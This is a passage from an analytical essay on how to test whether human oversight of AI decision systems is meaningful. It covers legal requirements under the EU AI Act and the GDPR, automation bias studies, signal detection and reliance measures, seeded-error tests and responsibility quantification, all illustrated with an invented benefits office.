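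Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a serious objection to both tracking and tracing. When people weigh reasons against each other, no single option may be rationally preferable. For example, the benefits office might have one emergency grant left and have to choose between a family facing eviction and a patient who can't afford to travel to hospital. If the reasons favour neither, we can't check whether the AI tracked them by asking whether it chose correctly. A manager could explain why either choice was acceptable, but not why the AI chose one over the other.

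Defenders of the account can reply that tracking only requires the system to avoid options that the reasons rule out. When several options remain, the system can return the choice to a person or follow a tie-breaking rule a person has adopted. This reply works if the system can recognise a tie, but a system that misses one may settle it without telling anyone. Over thousands of grants, an AI that always favoured families would create a policy nobody had chosen. Inspectors would need to look for such patterns, because each decision would be defensible by itself.

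### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can override and stop them, understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

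These requirements cover most of the first three conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose, but little in the Act corresponds to the fourth, fitting intentions. Writing just before the Act was adopted, they also noted that Article 14 mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. The case of the reviewer who couldn't see the payslips shows why that omission matters. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a test of how many errors reviewers catch would be relevant evidence, but the article doesn't specify how many they must catch.

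Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, argued that the lender made the decision on a loan. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

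In the benefits office, 270 of the AI's 300 recommended refusals (90%) became final. A claimant's lawyer might cite this figure as evidence that the office draws strongly on the AI, especially if an outside company runs it, as in the SCHUFA case. But a perfect reviewer would have confirmed 240 of the refusals (80%), because that many were correct. The office would therefore need evidence that the reviewer made their own judgement.

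The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version contains the test of meaningful human involvement that the ICO applies, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The law allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a chance to contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which would include the medical records in a disability claim.

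None of these laws contains a checklist of accepted evidence, but their wording suggests what would help the benefits office and what would not.

| Legal test | Evidence that would help | Evidence that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Tests showing that reviewers understand the output and that overrides work; training records | A stop button that nobody has learned to use |
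| GDPR, Article 22, after SCHUFA | Records showing that reviewers weighed other information and that it could change the outcome | A human signature on a decision that nearly always follows the AI |
| UK law and ICO guidance | Records of a reviewer with authority assessing the claim before the decision took effect | Routine confirmation, or a review that happens only after a complaint |

An organisation could pass one test and fail another. An AI with an excellent interface might satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act, but if the reviewer is too busy to use the interface, the organisation's decisions are still solely automated under the GDPR.

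### Do oversight rules ask too much of people?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which people do badly. Of the 41 policy documents he examined from around the world, 20 restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that most of the evidence was against all three approaches. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, but typically in harmful ways.

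Green also thinks the task itself may be unreasonable. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask those same people to check the predictions. He finds a related contradiction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment that let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion to ignore it.

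His other main criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame for their failures. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Those who want to redesign oversight reply that failures under poor conditions don't show what people can do under better ones. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which people caught machine errors. They also describe a method in which the AI proposes a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one. If the set contains one answer, the AI decides, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. This made decisions more accurate on certain tasks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight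 of AI* (2025) applies work design theory and suggests that more motivating and satisfying oversight jobs could make overseers more likely to have appropriate intentions.

Green's argument about skill is also weaker than it looks. A reviewer who is less accurate than an AI overall can still recognise particular errors, perhaps because they can telephone an employer and the AI can't. Green accepts that better design, such as asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, could bring some improvement, and he calls the limit of such improvements an open empirical question. His evidence is good reason to doubt existing arrangements, but it doesn't show that no arrangement can work.

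But redesign doesn't answer his criticism about legitimacy. If an algorithm is unjust even when it is accurate, a more capable reviewer only makes it easier to defend. Green therefore proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it. They would have to show that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on human discretion, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that people can oversee it in practice. He recommends testing the last point in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's justification.

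The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Advocates of redesign identify what an overseer needs, and Green wants proof that overseers have it before anyone relies on them. He is right to put the burden of proof on the organisation, since a claimant can't inspect the reviewer's workload or the payment system. If a trial in the benefits office matched the invented figures, 50 entitled people would still be refused in every 1,000 claims after human review. The office would have to justify using the AI with that many wrong refusals, and it wouldn't be enough to say that a person checks every claim.

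## Is the reviewer judging or only confirming?

The figures from the invented benefits office can't show how carefully the reviewer checked the 950 recommendations they left unchanged. To learn how much judgement the reviewer exercises, an evaluator has to check whether the reviewer objects more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Organisations can more easily collect the override rate (the share of recommendations the reviewer changes) and the time spent on each case, but both are easy to misread.

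### Override rates and review times

Three hypothetical reviewers each overturn 50 of the office's 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong. The first picks 50 claims at random, the second is the office's own reviewer, and the third is an expert who knows the AI's weaknesses.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected (of 100) | Correct recommendations overturned (of 900) | Wrong decisions after review |
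|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| The office's reviewer | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Expert | 48 | 2 | 54 |

All three reviewers have an override rate of 5%. Without review, the office would make 100 wrong decisions, so the random reviewer increases the errors while the expert nearly halves them.

Requiring reviewers to overturn a minimum share of recommendations wouldn't help. If the AI improved until it was wrong on only 10 claims in 1,000, a perfect reviewer would overturn 1% of its recommendations. A 5% minimum would force that reviewer to overturn 40 correct ones as well.

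A low override rate can also reflect pressure from managers. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Staff could override it. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), reports that they had too much work and too little guidance, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. We can't learn much about anyone's judgement from the override rate in those offices.

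Even very good records may not show whether a reviewer is judging or only confirming. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists read for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of its flags in the first year after it was introduced and 12% by the second year.

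The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have started to defer. Which is true depends on how many flags were false, and we can't tell that from the agreement rates. If 12% were false, the radiologists were too sceptical at first and then became accurate. If 30% were false, they may have started out accurate and then begun to accept false alarms.

Repeat scans are only a partial check. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan involved the AI, 3.8% had another within 30 days, and those patients were probably not typical. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found, both found no clot in 54% of the repeat scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have cleared.

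The same study shows how one override rate can have opposite causes. The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of the flags, while those at 8% and those at 45% both accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the AI and the most engaged were vetting it.

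Review time is more useful for ruling out careful review than for confirming it. In the workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An office that allows 15 seconds for a long benefits file can be sure that nobody is weighing the evidence. But ten minutes per file doesn't prove that anyone is, because the reviewer may have spent the time correcting the wording of the letter or away from their desk.

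The time from ordering a scan to diagnosis is a poor guide to how long anyone looked at the images, because it includes waiting in a queue and the AI moved flagged scans to the front. At the radiologists' hospitals, this time stayed at an average of 3.6 hours even as each radiologist's monthly load rose from 5.3 to 10.4 of these scans.

### Sensitivity and readiness to object

Signal detection theory can separate a reviewer's skill from their caution. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. In the standard version of the theory, each case gives the reviewer some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but the overlap is large because some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The reviewer objects whenever the doubt passes a threshold.

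Sensitivity, written d', measures how well the reviewer's doubt separates wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, c, measures how much doubt the reviewer needs before objecting. The formulas are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and F is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of one half gives zero, and smaller proportions give negative numbers. For the benefits office:

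H = 30/100 = 0.30, so z(H) = −0.52

F = 20/900 = 0.022, so z(F) = −2.01

d' = −0.52 + 2.01 = 1.49

c = (0.52 + 2.01) / 2 = 1.27

A reviewer with a d' of zero can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. The random reviewer scores zero and the expert scores 2.80. The office's reviewer scores 1.49, and would pick out the wrong recommendation about 85% of the time if shown one wrong and one right. So this reviewer exercises some judgement, but still lets 70 of the 100 errors through.

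The reviewer's criterion of 1.27 shows a strong bias towards confirming, but most of that bias is sensible because the AI is right nine times out of ten. With a neutral criterion of zero, the same reviewer would catch 77 errors but overturn 206 correct recommendations, and the office would make 229 wrong decisions instead of 90.

How much it deserves depends on p, the share of its outputs that are wrong, and on k, how many times worse it is to miss an error than to overturn a correct output. The criterion that does the least harm is:

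c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d'

With p at 0.1 and the two mistakes equally bad, this gives a best criterion of 1.48, so the reviewer is if anything slightly too ready to object. If missing an error is three times as bad, the best criterion is 0.74, and the reviewer would catch about 50 errors and overturn about 62 correct recommendations. An office therefore can't call its reviewer too deferential until it has decided how bad each kind of mistake is.

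The answer may well differ between refusals and approvals, so the office should calculate d' and the criterion separately for each. For recommended refusals, the reviewer's d' is 1.30 and the criterion is 1.08. For recommended approvals, they are 1.49 and 1.42. The reviewer objects more readily to refusals, as they should if leaving someone without income is the worse mistake. The difference in sensitivity is too small to interpret, because the two figures are based on only 60 and 40 errors.

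The method assumes that doubt follows a normal curve with the same spread for wrong and right outputs. Analysts can't test this assumption with a single pair of rates, but they can if reviewers also report how confident they are in each decision. If a reviewer never overturns a correct output, z(F) is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to each count.

Signal detection also works, at least roughly, for people who supervise agents. The two caseworkers each interrupted the benefits agent in 9% of turns. The one who stopped eight of the 10 improper requests has a d' of about 3.1, and the one who stopped only one has a d' of about 0.07. However, the formula treats every turn as a separate case, even though one bad step by an agent can make all the later ones wrong. It also scores an objection the same whether it comes before or after the agent sends the request.

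### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

When the reviewer confirms a wrong refusal, d' can't show whether they would have made the same mistake alone. They may have known the right answer and abandoned it because the AI disagreed. This tendency to follow a machine against one's own evidence is the worrying part of automation bias. Detecting it requires recording the reviewer's opinion before they see the AI's recommendation.

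Schemmer and colleagues developed a pair of measures that use this first opinion. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as one of three main approaches. Each participant decides a case alone, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. The measures cover only the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at the start:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR):** of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the correct answer.
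- **Relative self-reliance (RSR):** of the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

In the benefits office, reviewers are right on 850 of 1,000 claims alone and the AI is right on 900. If both are wrong on 40 of them, a trial might look like this:

| First opinion | AI's recommendation | Claims | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|
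| Right | Right | 790 | 790 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

RAIR is 90/110, or 82%, and RSR is 30/60, or 50%. These results match the office's original figures of 30 errors caught and 20 correct recommendations overturned, but they also separate two kinds of missed error. Of the 70 errors the reviewer missed, 40 were on claims they would have got wrong without any AI, and 30 were on claims where they gave up a correct answer. Training in benefits law might help with the 40, but to reduce the 30, the office needs to change how it presents the recommendations.

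A manager should look at the two measures together. A reviewer who copies every recommendation has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who never switches has the reverse. Someone who switches at random in 60% of disagreements scores 60% and 40%. The two figures add up to about 100% for anyone who switches without regard to who is right, so the reviewer's total of 132% is evidence that they can tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

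The drawback is that asking for a first opinion changes the job and, as Green accepts, may itself improve people's decisions. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may therefore do worse than the trial suggests. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also notes that there has been little research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

### Seeded errors

All these calculations require knowing which recommendations were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025) point out that for some oversight tasks, such as judging whether a hiring decision is fair, people disagree even about the correct outcome. They conclude that for now expert testimony seems to be the only viable way to prove automation bias in law.

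Where correct answers exist, an organisation can create its own evidence by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that the image was a test. The benefits office could attach wrong recommendations to claims it has already investigated, but it would have to make sure that no seeded refusal reached a claimant.

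The test needs many seeded errors. If a reviewer catches 30 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 22% to 40%. If they catch 6 of 20, it runs from about 15% to 52%, which fits both a poor reviewer and a fairly good one. To show reliably that training had raised the rate from 30% to 40%, the office would need around 360 seeded errors before the training and another 360 after it. It would also need to check how often the reviewer overturns correct recommendations, since a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every seeded error.

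Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Signal detection theory offers one explanation. If the benefits AI were wrong on only 1% of claims, a reviewer with a d' of 1.49 who wanted to make the fewest wrong decisions would need a criterion of about 3.1, and would catch about one error in 100. Unless missed errors are much worse than wrong overrides, a reviewer with that skill should hardly ever object to such an AI.

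If the office then added 40 seeded errors to 1,000 claims, the share of wrong recommendations would rise from 1% to nearly 5%. Reviewers would probably become more alert, so their catch rate on the seeded errors would overstate their catch rate without seeding. The office can avoid this problem by seeding all the time, so that the tested conditions are also the normal ones. The extra alertness is then a benefit, although reviewers have to spend time on invented mistakes.

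Permanent seeding might also help motivate reviewers. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and more expensive it can be to motivate people to oversee it. A reviewer who might go weeks without seeing a real error has little to show for staying attentive. Seeded errors give the reviewer something to find, and the employer can reward them for finding it.

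But reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded mistakes, particularly if the same few types keep coming back. Seeding also covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of. A reviewer could catch every misread payslip and still not notice that the AI treats one group of claimants unfairly.

Occasionally a technical fault introduces errors by accident, as it did at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where some risk scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, cites this study as a promising example of oversight.

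Regulators don't yet require tests of this kind. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued that they should. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias or whether a stop button exists. It is cheap, but an organisation can tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. A test requires people who know how to run experiments, its results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat it. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using tests where a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist will rarely be enough for benefits decisions, because it can't show how many wrong refusals get through.

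### Do reviewers follow wrong advice?

Mammography provides some of the clearest evidence of automation bias. In an experiment that EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience. A newer experiment used 60 mammograms. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that these included 14 false negatives (cancers that the AI missed) and 14 false positives. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI missed the cancer, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 cancers to between five and six.

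The researchers also tracked the radiologists' eyes. When the AI had missed a cancer, radiologists were less likely to fix their gaze on it, and looked at it for less time. This is much better evidence than total review time, because it shows that the AI's mistake changed where people looked. It suggests that radiologists missed some cancers because they never properly examined that part of the image, rather than because they misjudged what they saw. Nearly half of the AI's suggestions were wrong, far more than in normal use. Radiologists who noticed this should have become more suspicious of the AI, so the effect could be even larger in a clinic.

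*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task with less certain answers. 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it. Those who saw the recommendation were 19% more likely to agree with it than those who worked alone, especially when the AI rejected an idea.

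People often agree with an AI because both are looking at the same evidence, and a raw agreement rate includes those cases. This figure isolates the AI's influence by comparing that rate with how often the group that worked alone, without seeing the AI's advice, reached the same conclusions. But influence isn't always harmful, and both groups with AI screened better than the group without it.

The largest of these experiments seems at first to show the opposite of automation bias. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals then chose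 whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well.

One group of professionals had no AI, another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had. Following either AI would have earned most of them significantly more than their own choices did. Yet even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals picked that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

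The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they discriminated against women. The AI's bias affected their decisions even though they disagreed with it often enough that an auditor would probably conclude they were thinking for themselves. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that oversight works.

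The stakes were only a few euros, and choosing between two strangers on six facts is simpler than real hiring. But the interviews that followed suggest the problem isn't limited to the laboratory. Participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that they never found out whether its recommendations had been right. Seeded errors would give reviewers some of that feedback.

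HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and the candidates' names and affiliations signalled their race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias in the simulated AI's suggestions. When candidates are equally good, a reviewer finds nothing in their files to justify overruling the AI, and no single choice looks wrong. An organisation could detect this kind of deference only by comparing many decisions.

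Other research finds that experts give AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings. A radiologist and an AI that study the same X-ray may both mistake the same shadow for disease, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

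These results are compatible with those on automation bias, because the same person can both reject correct advice and follow wrong advice. In the trial at the benefits office, the reviewer rejected correct advice in 20 cases where they needed it and gave up their own correct answer to follow the AI in 30 others. A single score for "trust in AI" would average the two kinds of mistake and might make the reviewer's level of trust look appropriate. Telling that reviewer to trust the AI less would prevent some of the 30 mistakes but lead them to reject correct advice more often.

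### Do explanations help?

There is only weak evidence that showing reviewers the AI's reasons helps them tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people correctly overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people a little more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, which in signal detection terms is a shift in criterion with little change in sensitivity.

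This pattern is easy to mistake for progress. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more, such as showing its recommendation in a larger font, will raise their overall accuracy. Evaluators therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

Other explanations have clearer drawbacks. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples led people to accept more good advice than explanations that listed the important features of a case. But people who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. The estimated fall in this measure, called relative self-reliance, ranges from 1% to almost 25%, so it may be trivial or serious. Lane and colleagues found that written rationales increased compliance without improving the quality of screening,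 and saw signs that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. People seem to have used a persuasive, consistent story as a shortcut for judging whether the advice was sound.

One experiment points the other way. Researchers showed radiologists deliberately manipulated AI outputs, which is close to a seeded-error test. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the least experienced readers showed automation bias in 41.7% of these cases with standard AI, and still in 20.0% when the researchers added explanations, including heat maps of the image. The most experienced readers showed it in 30.0% with standard AI.

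The difference may lie in what a reviewer can check. A heat map points to a place on the scan, and a radiologist can look there and see nothing wrong. A fluent paragraph about why an innovation will fail gives the reviewer nothing similar to check. If this is right, the benefits AI should link each reason to a line in a payslip or bank statement, and the office should test the new display with errors planted on purpose before relying on it.

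### Loss of skill

Mitchell and colleagues warn that overseers may lose the skills they need as they spend more time working with an AI. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* lists this loss of skill among the professional effects of AI and describes trainees as especially vulnerable. Records of assisted work can't reveal the loss, because the AI's help improves the results. The direct test is to measure how people perform without the AI.

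Budzyń and colleagues (2025) came close to such a test in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced an AI that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 10.5).

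The fall is large for such a short period, which calls for caution as well as concern. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who had never used the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. For example, the centres carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired doctors may find less. The doctors may also have kept their skill but grown used to waiting for a prompt, in which case they might recover after a few weeks without one. A study that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then tested them all without it, could rule out most of these alternatives.

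The benefits office could run a small version of this test by withholding the recommendation on a random sample of claims each month. If unaided accuracy fell from 85% to 80%, the office would need about 900 unaided claims in each period to detect the change reliably. It should also keep a few reviewers who mostly work without AI, to check whether accuracy fell because the claims became harder. These reviewers would also be the only benchmark for new recruits who have always worked with the AI, since those recruits have no earlier record to compare with.

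Unaided accuracy and skill at spotting the AI's mistakes could also change in opposite directions. For example, a reviewer might forget some benefits law while learning where the AI goes wrong. The office would therefore need to keep seeding errors and track both d' and unaided accuracy over time.

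## How much of the system's output does the human determine?

A reviewer's sensitivity, d', measures how well they tell wrong recommendations from right ones, but not how much of the office's output depends on the reviewer. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer propose measuring this dependence as the fraction of the total uncertainty about the final action that remains once the automation's output is known. They call this fraction the human's causal responsibility, which is separate from the person's official duties and legal liability.

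### From uncertainty to a share

The measure comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty as entropy. The entropy of a final decision, X, is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each possible decision. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. In the invented benefits office, 290 of the 1,000 claims end in refusal: the 270 recommended refusals that the reviewer confirms and the 20 recommended approvals that they overturn. The other 710 end in approval. Someone who knows only these totals faces this much uncertainty about any one claim:

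H(X) = −(0.29 log₂ 0.29 + 0.71 log₂ 0.71) = 0.87 bits

Knowing the AI's recommendation, Y, removes most of that uncertainty. The reviewer overturns 10% of recommended refusals, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each of those claims. They overturn only 2.9% of recommended approvals, which leaves 0.19 bits. The average, weighted by the number of claims of each kind, is the conditional entropy:

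H(X|Y) = 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.27 bits

The human share is the ratio of the two:

H(X|Y) / H(X) = 0.27 / 0.87 = 0.31

The reviewer departs from the recommendation on only 5% of claims, so the 31% is not the share of claims they decide. It is higher than 5% because entropy measures unpredictability, and rare departures are hard to predict.

The result also depends on which of the AI's outputs the office records. The general formula accounts for everything the AI observed, concluded and selected. Suppose the AI marks 60 of its 300 recommended refusals as doubtful, and 27 of the reviewer's 30 corrections fall among those 60. An analyst who knows about the marks can predict the corrections much better, so the reviewer's share falls from 0.31 to 0.25. An office that logs only "refuse" or "approve" would still calculate 0.31 and credit the reviewer with too much.

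The formula should use the action that takes effect, even if the reviewer chose a different one. If a software update restores 12 of the 30 refusals that the reviewer overturned, the reviewer's share of what happens to claimants is 0.26. Douer and Meyer also assume that the system adds no random noise of its own. If a fault changed some decisions at random, the formula would also credit those changes to the reviewer.

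### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also use the measure to predict how much influence a rational person should have. Their example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who can always overrule it. The operator and the automation each have a d', which here measures how well they tell targets from non-targets, whereas in the benefits office it measured the ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

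The table shows the operator's share when the operator and the automation want the same things.

| Automation's d' divided by the human's | Human share |
|---|---|
| Below one third | Nearly all |
| 1, both poor | 60–80% |
| 1, both good | 40–60% |
| Above 2 | Below 20% |
| Above 3 | Close to zero |

If the operator's judgment and the automation's advice are both poor, the operator gains little from the advice and relies mostly on their own judgment. If both are good, the operator gives them similar weight.

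The operator determines more of the output when their preferences differ from those of the automation's designers. In one example, the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, and the operator's share is below 10% when both require similar amounts of evidence to classify something as a target. If their criteria differ by a factor of more than ten, the share rises to between 40% and 50%. A rational operator then follows the automation's advice less because it suits the operator's aims less well, even though the operator is no better at recognising targets than before.

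This makes the share a poor target for regulation. If a benefits office had to give its reviewer a share of at least 0.4, it could comply by buying a worse AI or by setting a good one to refuse whenever it was uncertain.

The model also gives the same share to an operator who must approve every engagement and to one who can only abort them, because both make the same choice from the same information. But this result depends on ignoring time and effort. If refusals at the benefits office take effect by default and the reviewer has time to look at only half of them, the reviewer might overturn 15 instead of 30, and their share would fall from 0.31 to 0.24.

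The predictions rest on other strong assumptions: the person is rational and knows how accurate the automation is; the abilities of both stay constant, with no learning or fatigue; and the two use unrelated evidence, as when an operator looks at an object while a sensor measures its electromagnetic signature.

The last of these assumptions fails in the benefits office, because the reviewer and the AI read the same file. With error rates of 10% and 15%, both would be wrong on about 15 claims in 1,000 if their errors were unrelated, but in the office's trial both were wrong on 40. The reviewer adds less to the AI's recommendation than they would if the errors were unrelated. The measured share of 0.31 is therefore not good evidence that the reviewer defers too much, even though the two are nearly equally accurate, which would suggest a share of around a half.

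### Do people take the share that the model predicts?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on students at Tel Aviv University. The participants played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. The items appeared on the screen as rectangles, and defective ones tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed an automated aid's classification of each item. The researchers set each participant's sensitivity by changing how far the two ranges of length overlapped.

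In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with a weak aid and a strong one. In the second, 30 students with low sensitivity used two strong aids. One had an alarm threshold suited to the participants' own payoffs, while the other's threshold was so low that it flagged 65% of the intact items.

| Experiment | Participant's d' | Aid's d' | Aid's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share |
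|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Suited | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.3 | Suited | 12% | 46% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | Suited | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Suited | 47% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | Suited | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | Too ready to flag | 73% | 85% |

Across the six conditions, the predicted and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, so the model ranks the conditions well, but a predicted share can still be far from the measured one. Weak participants with a strong, well-suited aid had nearly four times the influence the model predicted, and the second experiment reproduced the result.

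The extra influence made performance worse. In the first experiment, these participants reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the aid, while the aid alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the light. Careless mistakes could also raise the measured human share, because the formula counts any unpredictable choice as the human's contribution. But the participants adjusted their thresholds to the light only about half as much as they should have, which suggests they gave the aid too little weight. Douer and Meyer conclude that the participants overestimated their own ability.

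The students also rated how much they had contributed, from 1 to 7. In the first experiment, the weak participants gave themselves an average of 2.5 with the strong aid and 4.3 with the weak aid. Average ratings followed the measured shares closely across the six conditions, but the ratings depended more on how good people thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. A reviewer who overestimates an AI may therefore underestimate how much the output depends on them.

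The questions were mainly about reliance on the aid, so we can infer little from the answers about guilt or moral responsibility. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right. Real reviewers often don't get this feedback, and may judge their own contribution less accurately as a result. The professionals in the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues complained about not getting it.

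### The dairy operator

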